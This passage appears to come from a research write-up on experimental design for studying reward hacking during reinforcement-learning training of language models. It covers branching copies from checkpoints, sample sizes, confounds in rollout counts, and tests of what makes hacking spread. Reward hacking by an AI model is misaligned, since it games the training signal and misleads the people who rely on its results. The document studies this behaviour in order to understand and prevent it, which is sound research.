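All the copies have the same history, so chance events before the copies were made can't explain a difference between the changed and unchanged ones. The unchanged copies show how much the outcome varies without the change. If every unchanged copy hacks and no changed copy does, the probability of getting that split by chance is 1 in 20 with three copies of each kind, 1 in 70 with four and 1 in 252 with five.

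Detecting a partial effect takes more copies. A researcher needs about 17 of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the hacking rate from 60 to 10 per cent. Wong and her co-authors' runs took 8 to 12 processor-hours each on H200s. Copies branched at the halfway point would take half as long, so 34 of them would take about 140 to 200 processor-hours.

Unchanged copies are informative on their own if they start from several checkpoints. If half of the copies from step 40 go on to hack but all of the copies from step 60 do, something between those steps made hacking nearly certain, and investigators can look for it in the rollouts from that period. In the Wordle run, copies from group 80 would show whether a return to normal play was typical or lucky.

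An experiment on copies of one checkpoint supports conclusions only about that checkpoint. Even twenty branches sample only one parent run, so a claim about the training recipe requires repeating the experiment with parents trained from different seeds.

Changing only one factor is difficult. *SimHack* found that more rollouts per problem can make hacking start earlier, and suggests that larger samples discover rare hacks sooner. But going from 16 to 64 rollouts on 16 problems also raises the total per step from 256 to 1,024, which makes the gradient less noisy. Using four problems with 64 rollouts each would keep the total at 256 but make each batch less varied. If hacking started earlier in both 64-rollout versions, the explanation that larger samples find rare hacks sooner would be more convincing.

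A researcher could test the two causal accounts above by training modified copies of the starting model. To test starting frequency, they could lightly fine-tune copies to use the same neutral word in 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of answers, then train them all with the same reward. To test the association with success, they could make every copy use the word in 1 per cent of answers, with some copies using it mostly in good answers and others mostly in bad ones. If Wang and colleagues are right, the word will spread sooner in the copies that use it mostly in good answers. If it spreads equally fast in both groups, the pattern in their six runs probably has another cause, such as rarity.

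The same design can test whether a logged metric contributes to hacking. If low entropy helps an exploit take over, copies trained with a bonus for higher entropy should hack less often or later. A metric that fails this test could still help detect hacking, because it can predict hacking without causing it.
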